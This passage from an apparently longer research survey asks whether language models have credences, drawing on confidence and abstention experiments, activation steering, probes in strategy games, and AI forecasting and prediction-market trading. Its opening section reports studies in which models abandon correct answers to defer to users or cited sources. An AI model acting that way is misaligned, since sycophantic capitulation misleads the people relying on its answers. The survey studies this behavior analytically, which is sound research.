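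Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, attributed the same false claim to different sources to separate the effect of evidence from deference to the user. GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 gave up right answers more often for an apparently credible source than for the user, and more often as a source's stated accuracy rose. It made little difference whether the user or only a private grader would see the reply, though a habit of agreeing learned from users' approval might persist when no user is watching. An unsupported claim had more influence when it came from the user than from a neutral third party, so some deference remains. *BASIL* (2025) uses a similar control, measuring how far a model's probability shifts when a belief is attributed to the user instead of someone else.

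These designs could be combined to measure deference and credence together. On a log-odds scale, where a probability p becomes ln[p/(1 − p)], Gemma's switch points were 1.2, 2.4 and 3.2, while a Bayesian's would be 0, 0.4 and 0.8. Gemma therefore had a constant bias of about 1.2 toward changing its answer, and it gave the adviser's accuracy more than twice the weight a Bayesian would. Repeating the experiment with the same stated accuracies, but with the user as the adviser, would show whether the constant bias grows. If the bias grew and the weight on accuracy stayed the same, the increase would measure deference to the user, and the model's initial confidence would still predict which answers it kept.

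## Which internal signal drives the choice

A model's confidence can predict which answers it keeps without influencing that choice, because both might depend on something else, such as how familiar the question looks. To test for this, researchers can change the internal signal that carries confidence, without changing the prompt, and see whether the choice changes. This is rarely possible with people, but anyone who runs an open model can edit its internal activity as it reads a prompt.

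### Finding a direction and shifting it

At each layer, a language model represents every token as a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. To find a direction for confidence, researchers average the activations on questions where the model is confident, do the same for questions where it isn't, and subtract the second average from the first. Suppose the lists had only two numbers and the averages were (3, 1) and (1, 2). The direction would be (2, −1). Adding half of it to activations of (2, 2) on a new question gives (3, 1.5), which is closer to the confident average, and the model continues its computation from there. Researchers call this steering. They can also train a probe to predict confidence from the activations and use the probe's weights as the direction.

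The direction contains every difference between the two groups of questions, so if the confident group were mostly about sport, adding the direction would also push the model toward sport. A very large push can produce activations that never occur in ordinary use, and the resulting choice would be weak evidence of how the model normally decides.

### An abstention experiment in four phases

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* used 1,000 factual questions with four options each. In phase 1, each model had to pick an option. The researchers recorded the chosen option's token probability, rescaled to match the model's accuracy on a separate set of questions. They also showed the model its answer and asked it to rate its confidence on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". In phase 2, they asked the same questions with abstaining as a fifth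 option. Because both confidence measures came from phase 1, when the model couldn't abstain, they couldn't reflect a decision to abstain.

GPT-4o abstained on 56.6 percent of the questions in phase 2, and its accuracy on the rest was 69.1 percent, compared with 63.7 percent on all questions in phase 1. The researchers fitted a formula that, leaving out a small correction for the difficulty of the question, amounts to

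P(abstain) = 1/(1 + e^((c − T)/τ))

where c is the rescaled token probability from phase 1. T is the fitted threshold, the confidence at which the model abstains half the time. The *policy temperature* τ measures how gradually the choice changes around that threshold. For GPT-4o, T was about 77 percent and τ about 20 points, so it would abstain 73 percent of the time at a confidence of 57 percent and still 27 percent of the time at 97 percent.

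Confidence had about ten times the effect of the question's difficulty, its wording, or how easily a search could find relevant text. But it left most of the variation unexplained, with a pseudo-R² of 0.11, where 0 means no better than predicting the average rate every time. The threshold of 77 percent doesn't show that GPT-4o was especially cautious, because the prompt warned that some questions might have no correct option, although all of them did. If the model assumed that a third of the questions were unanswerable, its confidence of 77 percent would fall to 51 percent, and answering only above that level would be reasonable.

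### Pushing the signal up and down

In phase 3, the researchers intervened by steering Gemma 3 27B, an open model, at the last token of the phase 2 prompt. Without steering, the model abstained on 28.2 percent of questions. The strongest steering toward low confidence raised this to 66.5 percent, and the strongest steering toward high confidence lowered it to 7.0 percent.

The effect is large, but the direction may have encoded more than confidence. The researchers built it by comparing questions where the best answer's probability was far above the abstain option's with questions where the lead was small. A model that always outputs its most likely option abstains exactly when this lead is negative, so the lead is almost the same thing as the choice. The direction might therefore partly encode the choice to answer rather than abstain. It probably encoded some confidence too, since the best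 answer's probability averaged 0.64 in one group and 0.29 in the other.

The researchers also estimate that 67 percent of the steering effect came from a shift of probability from abstaining to the answers, which they count as a change in confidence, and 26 percent from a change in the rule that turns confidence into a choice. This breakdown has the same weakness, because any intervention that makes the model stop abstaining must shift probability from abstaining to answering, whether it acts on confidence or on the rule.

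### Stated thresholds and ignored penalties

In phase 4, the prompt told the models to answer only if their confidence was above a stated threshold, which ranged from 0 to 100 percent. Abstention rose with the threshold. For GPT-4o, the threshold at which it was equally likely to answer or abstain was roughly

1.80 × confidence − 97.6

with both in percent. A model that followed the instruction exactly would switch when the threshold equaled its confidence, but at a confidence of 80 percent GPT-4o switched at a threshold of 46. The switch was also gradual, with a policy temperature of 31 points. At that confidence, it would abstain 24 percent of the time when the threshold was 10, 53 percent when it was 50, and 80 percent when it was 90. The instruction called for never abstaining in the first two cases and always abstaining in the last.

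GPT-4o may have abstained too much because the prompt in this phase described abstaining as asking an "oracle" model for advice, just after mentioning an oracle that knows all the correct answers. Since asking carried no penalty, it made sense to ask such an oracle on every question.

These results can be consistent with RiskEval, in which abstention hardly changed as the penalty for errors rose, because confidence can determine which questions a model declines even if the penalty doesn't affect how many it declines. For example, a model that based every choice on its confidence, answering above 77 percent and abstaining below it, would decline the same questions at a penalty of 1 as at a penalty of 100.

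The prompts also differed, since phase 4 stated the threshold as a percentage and RiskEval gave only the penalty. Wording clearly matters, because Gemma 3 abstained less than 5 percent of the time at thresholds below 80 percent with the prompt that worked for GPT-4o. The researchers then tried 20 paraphrases and kept the one that made Gemma abstain on every question at a threshold of 100 percent. They also excluded Llama 3.1 70B from the analysis because it had abstained only 4 percent of the time in phase 2. The experiment therefore shows that confidence can guide abstention once a prompt gets a model to abstain, but RiskEval suggests that many prompts don't.

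### Predicting the decision and predicting the truth

The ratings on the ten-step scale were worse than the token probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones. But in all four models analyzed, the ratings helped predict abstention even after controlling for the token probabilities. Kumaran (2026) followed this up in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*.

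In his experiment, a model first answered a question and, in a separate call, rated its confidence in the answer. Neither prompt mentioned abstaining. Later, the model saw the question and its answer again, without the rating, and chose either to commit, which would show the answer to a fictitious user, or to abstain. He tested four models that answered without reasoning, including GPT-4o and Gemma 4 31B, on two sets of multiple-choice questions, which gave eight combinations of model and question set.

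Kumaran gave each measure of confidence two scores. The first is how often the measure ranked a right answer above a wrong one. The second is how often it ranked an answer the model later committed to above one the model abstained on. Both are the same kind of score as Smolin and Wilder's concordance, so guessing gives 0.5. The *decision–truth gap* is the second score minus the first, so a measure that scores 0.70 for decisions and 0.57 for correctness has a gap of 0.13.

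That was the median gap for ratings on the ten-step scale. For confidence stated as a number from 0 to 100, the median was 0.20, leaving out one combination in which nearly every answer was 100. For the rescaled token probabilities it was 0.02, not reliably different from zero. Four reasoning models, including Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2, had a median gap of 0.16 on the ten-step scale across four sets of questions. (Token probabilities are a poor comparison for reasoning models, which have usually settled on an answer before they write it.)

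The standard prompt for the decision urged the model to be careful. Without that advice, GPT-4o's abstention rate on one question set fell from 72 to 35 percent, but the ratings still predicted the decisions better than they predicted correctness. The model gave its ratings before it saw either wording, so we can't tell whether advice to be careful would have lowered the ratings too.

### Whether a cutoff explains the gap

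An honest forecaster can have a large decision–truth gap. Suppose she gives 60 percent confidence for half of her answers and 90 percent for the other half, and is right exactly that often. If she commits whenever her confidence is above 75 percent, it predicts every decision and scores 1. But it ranks a right answer above a wrong one only 70 percent of the time, counting ties as half, because many of her 60 percent answers are right and a few of her 90 percent answers are wrong. Her decision–truth gap is therefore 0.30, larger than that of any model on the ten-step scale.

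Kumaran recognizes this problem. On the rival account, stated confidence is only a noisy estimate of whether the answer is right, and the model commits whenever the estimate is above a cutoff. On his own account, stated confidence also contains a readiness to commit that is unrelated to correctness. To test between these accounts, he used the token probability as a stand-in for the evidence of correctness. He removed the part of stated confidence the token probability could predict and tested what the remainder predicted. He also did the reverse. The table shows the median scores for the eight combinations.

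| What remains | Predicting correctness | Predicting the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, without the part shared with token probability | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| Token probability, without the part shared with stated confidence | 0.69 | 0.63 |

Kumaran argues that if the rival account were true, the remainder of the stated confidence would be pure noise and predict neither the decision nor correctness. Since it does predict the decision, but not correctness, he concludes that it reflects a readiness to commit.

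This doesn't follow, because noise in a number also affects any decision based on that number. Suppose the token probability is 70 percent for every question in a batch, the stated confidence is 60 percent for a random half and 80 percent for the rest, and the model commits when its stated confidence is above 75 percent. Subtracting the shared part from the stated confidence leaves a remainder of −10 or +10 points, which predicts every decision but is unrelated to which answers are right. The first row of the table shows this pattern, and the rival account explains it without a separate readiness to commit.

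In several combinations, the remainder scored below 0.5 for correctness, which Kumaran takes as stronger evidence against the rival account. But if the stated confidence and the token probability share some errors, subtracting one from the other can produce a score below 0.5.

The analysis rules out the simpler view that the rating and the decision are independent readings of the same evidence, each with its own noise. Something beyond the token probability affects both, and the model can't have copied it from the rating, because the later prompt didn't include the rating. It could be a readiness to commit or a factual mistake that persists across conversations, just as a person who misremembers a date will state high confidence in it one day and bet on it the next.

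### The state before the decision

Kumaran also examined Gemma 4's activations just after it had processed its own answer, in a prompt that didn't mention abstaining. A probe trained on them predicted the later decision with a score of 0.94, while a probe for correctness reached only 0.66. The two probes used almost perpendicular directions. In Gemma 3 27B, the scores were 0.95 and 0.64.

The model was evidently close to a decision before anyone asked for one. The difference between the scores is less informative, because a model's decision depends only on the model and the prompt, so its activations could in principle predict it perfectly, while whether an answer is right also depends on facts the model may not know. A model with sincere but ill-informed credences would show the same difference.

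The steering results are stronger. Kumaran built one direction from high and low stated confidence and another from high and low token probability, then removed from each the part it shared with the other. He took both from activations recorded before the model could abstain, so they were less likely than the direction in the earlier experiment to encode the choice itself. Steering Gemma 4 toward low stated confidence raised abstention more than steering it toward high stated confidence lowered it, perhaps because the model abstained only about 15 percent of the time without steering. Steering along the direction specific to token probability also changed the model's decisions.

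At least two signals affect whether Gemma 4 commits to an answer, so comparing the choice with only one of them will show an imperfect match. This may partly explain why, in the study by Pal and colleagues, Llama's decisions to keep an answer looked perverse by one measure of confidence and sensible by another.

### Accurate information that the moves barely use

The activations may also contain good information that has little effect on the choice. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* tested Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B on three games with hidden information. In the simplest, the model and an opponent repeatedly choose A or B at the same time, and the model has to infer the fixed probability that the opponent picks A. The others are three-player poker with 20 cards and The Chameleon, in which one player doesn't know the secret word and tries to hide that.

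The researchers trained probes to predict the hidden facts, such as the opponent's strategy or card, from the model's activations just before it moved. In four of five comparisons, the probes were more accurate than the model's own answers about the same facts. They refer to the decoded information as the model's *internal beliefs*.

The researchers then steered the models along the probes' directions, for example toward believing that an opponent held a higher card. They compared the steered model's choices with those it made when the opponent really did hold such a card. In the A-or-B game, steering moved choices toward those made in the real situation in about 70 percent of trials, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. Steering did no better than chance for gpt-oss in the poker game. It also did no better than chance in The Chameleon, but there the researchers had used a cruder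 direction that was also poor at detecting the secret word.

One objection is that the probe found the wrong state. A different or richer state might guide the moves, and changing one part of it would have little effect even if the model acted sensibly on the whole. The researchers reply that the model would still be failing to use available information. The accurate estimate is present just before the move, in a form that the next layer can easily read, so if the state that guides the move does not depend on it, the model is not using what it has inferred to play well.

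They also have evidence that doesn't depend on steering. For the A-or-B game, they calculated what each model would have earned by making the best reply to the opponent's strategy, as read by the model's probe. That reply beat the model's own play in about 95 percent of games. Llama's play earned only 34 percent of the possible improvement over random moves. The best reply to what the models *said* about the opponent also beat their play, a comparison that doesn't use a probe.

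This reply explains why the models play badly, although some of the lost payoff has nothing to do with beliefs. The payoffs here were independent random numbers, so in half of all games one action is better whatever the opponent does. In the sample prompt, B earns 9.6 or 7.9 points where A earns 4.2 or 4.4, so choosing A is a mistake under any belief. Newer models seem to make fewer such mistakes. For GPT-5.4 mini, the gap between beliefs and actions largely closed in games with two actions but reopened in games with three.

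The reply is less helpful on credence, because the researchers define an internal belief as the best estimate a simple probe can read, whether or not the model uses it. On the functional reading, an unused estimate isn't a credence, just as a test result that a doctor never looks at isn't part of her opinion about the patient. Another of their results suggests that the models sometimes choose moves without using these estimates. When the models had to work out an opponent's type from its payoffs, the probes identified the type least accurately, yet the two larger models chose the best reply most often. They may have responded directly to the opponent's past moves without first identifying its type.

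### An estimate of the truth or a readiness to commit

Herrmann and Levinstein require a belief-like state to be accurate and to be used by the model. The states found in these experiments did well on one condition and poorly on the other. The estimates that probes read in the games were accurate but had little influence on the moves. The state behind Gemma 4's stated confidence influenced whether it committed to an answer but was only loosely related to whether the answer was right.

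Agreement between stated confidence and choice is therefore weaker evidence of a credence than it looks. A model that says "90 percent" and then keeps its answer may be reporting how likely the answer is to be true, or only how ready it is to give it. Kumaran doesn't deny that stated confidence is a kind of confidence. But a model could use a credence to decide which odds to accept when betting on an answer, and it could not use its readiness to give the answer that way. Smolin and Wilder's strongest models did adjust to different thresholds, and one hidden number predicted even their decisions about players' roles in Werewolf, which is hard to explain as a readiness to keep an answer.

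Researchers could test this directly by pushing the stated-confidence direction upward after the model has answered, then offering it a bet that its answer is *wrong*. If the direction encodes an estimate of how likely the answer is to be correct, the model should become less willing to take the bet and should demand better odds. If it encodes a general willingness to act, the model should take the bet more often. If it affects only whether the model gives its answer, the model's willingness to bet should not change, and the earlier match between confidence and commitment would reveal very little about what the model believes.

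## Live forecasting tournaments and trading on prediction markets

Forecasting tournaments help test whether a model's stated probabilities carry information about events or reflect only its readiness to give an answer. If they reflected only that readiness, the model should forecast poorly, because readiness to answer is unrelated to outcomes such as who wins an election. Some organizers also give models real or simulated money to trade on their forecasts in prediction markets.

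### Why the questions must still be open

A model may have read the outcome of a past event during training, and this is hard to rule out. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) gave six Claude and Qwen models 3,000 settled questions from Polymarket, a prediction market where people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens. The models saw only the question, with no news or prices. Li and colleagues treat questions that resolved on or after June 30, 2025 as new to all four Claude models. But they list training cutoffs of July 2025, August 2025 and January 2026 for three of the four, so those models may have seen some of the answers.

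Remembering answers seems to have helped little. Claude Opus 4.1, whose listed cutoff is March 2025, had a Brier score of 0.211 on questions that resolved before 2025 and 0.183 on the later ones. A model that was mostly recalling answers should have done much worse on the later questions, unless they were much easier.

Search creates another leak, because a program that looks for news from before a past date can return pages with later information. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of earlier analyses, describes this as a plausible problem for a system that seemed to beat a human crowd on 177 past questions. When a model forecasts an open question, nobody knows the outcome yet, so neither training data nor search can supply it, although the model can still copy other people's forecasts.

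Accuracy doesn't show that a forecast guides the model's choices. Suppose a model forecasts 500 elections very accurately and, in separate conversations, accepts every bet on them. Its Brier score would be excellent, but its bets would not depend on its forecasts. Inaccurate forecasts can also guide choices. In Joshi's chess games, the model captured the pieces it considered likely Regents, although it was almost always wrong about them.

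### The three parts of a Brier score

A Brier score mixes a forecaster's skill with the difficulty of the questions. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, separate the two with a formula from 1973, known as the Murphy decomposition. It sorts forecasts into groups by stated probability:

Brier score = uncertainty + calibration error − resolution

Uncertainty is ō(1 − ō), where ō is the share of all the events that happened, so it depends only on the questions. Calibration error is the average squared gap between a group's stated probability and the share of its events that happened. Resolution is the average squared gap between that share and ō, so it is high when the forecaster separates likely events from unlikely ones.

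For example, suppose a forecaster gives ten events a probability of 90 percent and ten others 20 percent. Seven of the first ten and one of the second ten happen, so ō is 0.4.

- Uncertainty is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.240.
- Calibration error is (0.2² + 0.1²)/2 = 0.025.
- Resolution is (0.3² + 0.3²)/2 = 0.090.

The Brier score is 0.240 + 0.025 − 0.090, or 0.175. Someone who said "40 percent" every time would have scored 0.240.

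Resolution measures the information in the forecasts. It depends on how the forecaster sorted the events, not on the numbers she attached, so it would be the same if she had written 60 and 50 percent for the two groups. Anyone who knows her record can correct her calibration error. Replacing 90 with 70 percent and 20 with 10 percent lowers her score to 0.150 without changing anything about her. If she bets as though each event in the first group had a 90 percent chance, the corrected numbers are more accurate but fit her choices less well.

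Because of the uncertainty term, a score also means little without a comparison. On the later questions that Li and colleagues used, a forecaster who always stated the overall frequency would have scored 0.216. The four Claude models did modestly better, scoring between 0.183 and 0.192, while Qwen2.5 7B did worse, at 0.234. Newer Claude models did no better than older ones.

### What an unannounced score can do

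A proper scoring rule can't give a model a reason to be honest if the model has no information about it, and models in tournaments often have none. Metaculus publishes the prompt its own bots use for yes-or-no questions. The prompt describes the model as a professional forecaster in a job interview, provides background and a news summary, and instructs it to give reasons and then a probability, but doesn't mention a scoring rule. If the organizers switched to a rule that rewarded exaggeration, the model would receive the same prompt and give the same answers.

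The score can still influence the developers. Outside teams competed for $50,000 in the spring 2026 tournament, so they had a reason to keep the prompts and models that scored well. This favors accurate forecasts, whether or not the model would act on the same probabilities. For example, the Metaculus prompt tells the model that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo. That advice may improve the forecasts while moving them away from the probabilities that would guide the model's choices without the advice.

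### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters, who have exceptional records in earlier tournaments. Its market questions come from forecasting platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus, and a program generates its dataset questions from sources such as economic statistics and stock prices. Entrants to the main leaderboard may use search, extra training and combinations of models.

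In July 2026, the institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that it could no longer statistically distinguish several systems from the superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, collects forecasts from several models, and uses another model to produce the final number. The test for a difference from the superforecasters gave a p-value of 0.41 for Cassi's system and between 0.14 and 0.16 for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecaster median on market questions.

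Failing to find a difference doesn't show that there is none. The superforecasters last made predictions for the benchmark in 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment for question difficulty. The institute plans a new round with them in fall 2026. Lightning Rod Labs, which develops forecasting models, reports in *AI reaches human superforecaster range* that the superforecaster median still ranked first overall in July. Earlier in the year, Good Judgment reported in *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026) that the superforecasters had a Brier score of about 0.039 on market questions, compared with 0.059 for the best AI system. Good Judgment sells the superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the comparison too.

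Entrants receive the market's price, so their scores on market questions are weak evidence of what they worked out for themselves. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared the entrants with that price as of August 11. Of the 527 forecasters with enough resolved questions to test, 442 had scored worse than the price, and none had reliably beaten it after a correction for multiple testing. Cassi's system and the superforecaster median came closest.

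Most entrants would therefore have done better to repeat the price. An entrant that did so would have an excellent Brier score and high resolution, but all the information would have come from other people. *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) reports that, on 400 past ForecastBench questions of both kinds, only the system it introduces reliably beat a baseline that used the crowd's estimate or a historical frequency and no language model.

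### The Metaculus tournaments

In the Metaculus bot tournament from January to April 2026, 173 bots answered 297 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten professional human forecasters answered 99 of the same questions, and the bots couldn't see their predictions.

Metaculus combined the forecasts of the ten best bots, chosen by their results on the other questions, and compared them with the professionals' combined forecasts. The bots scored −1.25 (95 percent confidence interval −4.87 to 2.37), where 0 is a tie and a negative score means the professionals did better. In the second quarter of 2025, a similar team had scored −20.03. On yes-or-no questions, the bots scored −2.51. Because the scores are logarithmic, this is roughly equivalent to giving the actual outcome a probability of 48.8 percent when the professionals gave it 50 percent.

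Nine of the ten professionals had a higher total score than any individual bot. The best bot alone scored −4.51 against the professionals' team, while teams of two to ten bots scored about −2. Adding many weaker bots to a team made its combined forecast worse.

Metaculus also runs bots that each use a single model, nearly all with the same prompt and a summary of the news. The best of these, which used GPT-5.1, finished in the top 20 of the full tournament but not the top 10. At least one Metaculus bot had finished in the top 10 of every earlier tournament. The winner, GreeneiBot2, runs several research processes in parallel and combines repeated forecasts. Metaculus' *FutureEval forecasting bot maker survey*, a separate summary of what developers had reported, concluded that such design choices matter much more once everyone uses a leading model.

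AI systems have since done well against people in the seasonal Metaculus Cup. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reported that on September 5, 2026 an AI won the Cup for the first time, with other AIs placing second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with the forecasting company Preseen, compares such results to exhibition matches and says they don't prove that AI forecasters equal the best humans. The Cup leaders are mostly systems built by specialized companies, and Astral Codex Ten's blog post *The AI Forecasting Agenda* puts general models such as ChatGPT and Claude about six months behind those systems.

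### Whose probability it is

A successful system's forecast may differ from the probability any of its models would state. Suppose three models put an event at 30, 60 and 75 percent, and the system reports the average, 55 percent. If the market price is 57 cents, the average favors betting against the event, but two of the three models should bet on it. A researcher who compared the system's forecast with one model's bets could therefore find that they disagree even if every model acted on its own probability.

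Correcting forecasts after the models have answered causes the same problem. The system that appeared to beat a crowd on 177 past questions had a Brier score of 0.0999 before correction, worse than the crowd's 0.0952. Its developers then adjusted its probabilities with Platt scaling, which fits a curve to past forecasts and outcomes, and the score improved to 0.0934. This improvement is not evidence about the model's credences, because the correction happened outside the model.

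The system as a whole might still have credences. On the functional reading, its combined forecasts would play that role if it consistently traded on them, even though no single model inside it held them. But tournaments that collect only forecasts don't give the system any choices to make.

### Returns from a fixed rule in Prophet Arena

Prophet Arena seems to offer the missing choices, because it reports how much money each model's forecasts would have made. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025) tested 23 models on 1,367 events that resolved before October 11, 2025 on Kalshi, an American prediction market. Three quarters of the events were in sports. Every model received the same news and current market prices. The table shows results for the five models the paper highlights. A return of 1.00 means breaking even, and the ranges are 95 percent confidence intervals.

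| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error | Return per $1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.184 | 0.042 | 0.943 ± 0.042 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.194 | 0.041 | 0.909 ± 0.101 |
| Market price | 0.187 | 0.069 | 0.899 ± 0.043 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.197 | 0.067 | 0.883 ± 0.053 |
| Grok 4 | 0.189 | 0.043 | 0.864 ± 0.052 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.219 | 0.060 | 0.805 ± 0.040 |

The models didn't make these bets. For each market, a fixed rule spends $1 on whichever contract looks like better value given the model's forecast. With p as the forecast, it buys Yes when

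p / (price of Yes) ≥ (1 − p) / (price of No)

and otherwise buys No. The return is therefore a second way of scoring the forecasts. A model that would have bet the opposite way every time, or refused every bet, would have received the same return, so these figures can't show whether any model acts on its probabilities.

The return also differs from the Brier score because it depends on which side of the price the forecast falls on. Suppose an event has a 60 percent chance and both contracts cost 50 cents. A forecast of 49 percent is off by only 11 points, but under the rule it leads to buying No, which returns 80 cents per dollar on average. A forecast of 95 percent leads to buying Yes, which returns an average of $1.20 per dollar even though the forecast is off by 35 points.

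The returns are uncertain partly because a few successful long shots can change the average a lot. At 2 cents each, $1 buys 50 contracts, but at 95 cents it buys barely more than one. Yang and colleagues report lower returns for Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash than for the market baseline in their table, although they write that leading proprietary models consistently earned more. The baseline forecaster repeats the market price, which makes the two sides of the rule equal, so the rule as written always buys Yes. The baseline's 0.899 reflects that default more than the information in market prices.

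GPT-5's advantage over the market in Brier score, 0.003, is too small to mean much. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate that detecting an advantage of 0.02 takes about 350 resolved yes-or-no questions, and that halving the advantage quadruples the number. By the same rule, detecting an advantage of 0.003 would take more than 15,000 questions. Prophet Arena has 72,136 yes-or-no markets, but many belong to the same event, such as one for each team that might win a championship, so they provide much less evidence than the same number of independent questions would.

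### How an accurate forecaster can lose money

Suppose a forecaster's probabilities are exactly right. She gives an event 52 percent, and the market offers both Yes and No for 51 cents. Arora and Malpani (2026), in *PredictionMarketBench*, give Kalshi's fee for an immediate purchase as

0.07 × price × (1 − price)

or 1.75 cents at this price. A Yes contract therefore costs her 52.75 cents and is worth 52. If she buys 1,000 of them, she loses $7.50 on average, although her forecast was perfect and the event really was slightly more likely than the price implied.

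She can also lose through the size of her bets when the edge is large. Suppose she finds ten events in a row with a 60 percent chance, each priced at 50 cents. Ignoring fees, a winning bet doubles the money staked. She has $1,000 and stakes 60 percent of what she has each time, so a win multiplies her money by 1.6 and a loss by 0.4. If six bets win and four lose, as her forecasts would lead her to expect, she ends with

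1,000 × 1.6⁶ × 0.4⁴ ≈ $429

and Kalshi's fee would reduce this to about $368. If she had followed the Kelly criterion and staked 20 percent each time, she would have ended with $1,223 before fees.

These losses would show different things about how she used her credences. In the first case, her credence didn't justify paying the price plus the fee. In the second, she was on the right side every time, and large stakes were the best choice if her utility is linear. A trading loss therefore doesn't show that a model ignored its forecasts.

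### Models that choose their own trades

*Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, let models decide what to buy, how much, and when to sell. It gave six models $10,000 of real money each to trade on Kalshi from January 12 to March 9, 2026. Every 15 to 45 minutes, each model received its account details and the current prices, and could search the web, take notes, and then trade. No model could put more than 15 percent of its account into one market. From February 9, the same models also traded real money on Polymarket, where they could search for markets instead of choosing from a fixed list. The win rate in the table is the share of settled positions that made money.

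| Model | Kalshi return | Kalshi trades | Polymarket return | Polymarket trades | Polymarket win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | −16.0% | 361 | −0.1% | 95 | 10.5% |
| Grok 4.20 | −20.0% | 424 | −1.9% | 18 | 71.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | −20.5% | 452 | −0.4% | 127 | 43.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −25.9% | 886 | −2.7% | 86 | 33.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −30.5% | 664 | −1.8% | 155 | 14.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | −30.8% | 129 | 0.0% | 0 | |

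Zhang and colleagues conclude that platform design strongly affects the results. That may be right, but the results are returns on the whole account, so a model that bets little can't lose much. Grok 4.1 Fast got the best Polymarket result by not trading. A fair comparison of the platforms would require the return on the money the models staked.

They also treat the win rate on settled positions as the cleanest measure of predictive accuracy, but it depends on the prices a model pays. A trader who buys only fairly priced 10-cent contracts will win about 10 percent of the time and break even before fees. On Polymarket, GLM-4.7 won far less often than Grok 4.20 but lost less money.

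The prompt told the models to estimate the true probability, calculate the expected profit after fees, and trade only if it was positive. The researchers kept the full transcripts, so a model's estimates could be compared with its trades. But the main results compare account values, which can't show whether the losses came from bad forecasts, from trades that didn't follow the forecasts, or from fees and excessive stakes. If a model wrote its estimate just before trading, the two could also agree because the model copied the estimate rather than because both reflected its credence.

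The trades are also hard to interpret because the prompt suggested two ways to make money. A model could buy a contract and hold it until the event was settled, or buy it hoping to sell at a better price. A model that expects other traders to become more optimistic may reasonably buy Yes at 60 cents while believing that the event has only a 50 percent chance. A researcher who read this trade as a bet on the event would wrongly conclude that it conflicts with the model's belief about the event.

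Four newer models traded simulated money for the last three days. Gemini 3.1 Pro made no trades on Kalshi. On Polymarket, it gained 6 percent in 76 trades, while Claude Opus 4.6 lost 10 percent in 59 trades. Three days are too few to separate skill from luck, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge for the Kalshi results.

Heavy trading can make a model's choices look worse than they were. Arora and Malpani had GPT-4.1 nano, a small model, trade in replays of four Kalshi events with $1,000 for each. It lost 2.77 percent in total, while a program that traded at random lost 0.13 percent. But the model traded 2,077 contracts and the random program only 83. The model lost 5.3 cents per contract and the random program 6.2, so the model's choices were no worse than random. Its total loss was larger because it traded 25 times as many contracts.

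Some AI forecasting companies have made money. Hindustan Times reports that FutureSearch, which took fifth place in the Cup, had gained 6 percent since June on an initial $100,000 at Kalshi by betting where its AI disagreed with the market. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months, the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history. Such an extreme case among a very large number of traders is weak evidence of what these systems usually earn. In both cases, the profits also reflect how people designed the system and its betting strategy.

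### The same forecasts under different trading rules

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Forecasting*, show how much depends on the trading rule. Their system, Raven-Agent, had traded on Polymarket and recorded its forecasts and the prices at the time. They replayed this record under five trading rules. Three used the forecasts only to pick trades or set stakes in simple ways. The other two also applied Raven-Agent's filters, which remove doubtful trades. One staked $10 on each remaining trade, and the other, the full system, staked a quarter of the Kelly amount.

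| Rule | Trades | Total staked | Return on stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 on every favorable forecast | 58 | $580 | −10.7% |
| Same trades, stakes proportional to the edge | 58 | $580 | −55.5% |
| $10 when the edge exceeds 5 points | 48 | $480 | −9.3% |
| $10 on trades that pass Raven-Agent's filters | 42 | $420 | −4.7% |
| Same filters, quarter-Kelly stakes | 42 | $820 | +15.9% |

The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.329, and those that passed the filters scored 0.258, both worse than the 0.250 that always forecasting 50 percent would have scored. Still, a rule that staked more on larger edges made a profit with the filters. It lost heavily without them, so the filters must have removed some confident mistakes. The profit came from only 42 trades in one period, and the same rule might easily do worse on the next set. With equal $10 stakes and another 90 trades from an earlier version of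 the system included, the return was 5.9 percent, with a confidence interval that included zero.

In all five rules, fixed code turned the forecasts into trades, and the language model couldn't override it. Wang and colleagues separate forecasting from trading because they consider instructions about risk in a prompt unreliable. This is sensible if the goal is to make money, but a test of the model's credences needs the model to choose the trades itself.

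*The Losing Winner* (Jang, Kim and Zhang, 2025) has the same limitation. Jang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, to predict whether Bitcoin would rise, fall or stay about level the next day. Its predictions became more accurate, but its trading returns fell. Wang and colleagues report that the most accurate version lost 14.8 percent and that a fixed rule carried out its trades. Jang and colleagues blame the training goal, which rewarded correct labels and ignored the size of price movements. A trader who gains 1 percent on each of nine days and loses 12 percent on the tenth is right 90 percent of the time but ends up about 4 percent poorer.

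Wang and colleagues also describe PolyBench, a 2026 benchmark by Cheng, Liu and Long that combines forecasts with records of the offers available on Polymarket at the time. Most of the models lost money under realistic trading conditions, even when they stated confident probabilities. As with the other losses, the probabilities may have been wrong, so the result doesn't show that the models failed to act on them.

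### Comparing trades with the same model's forecasts

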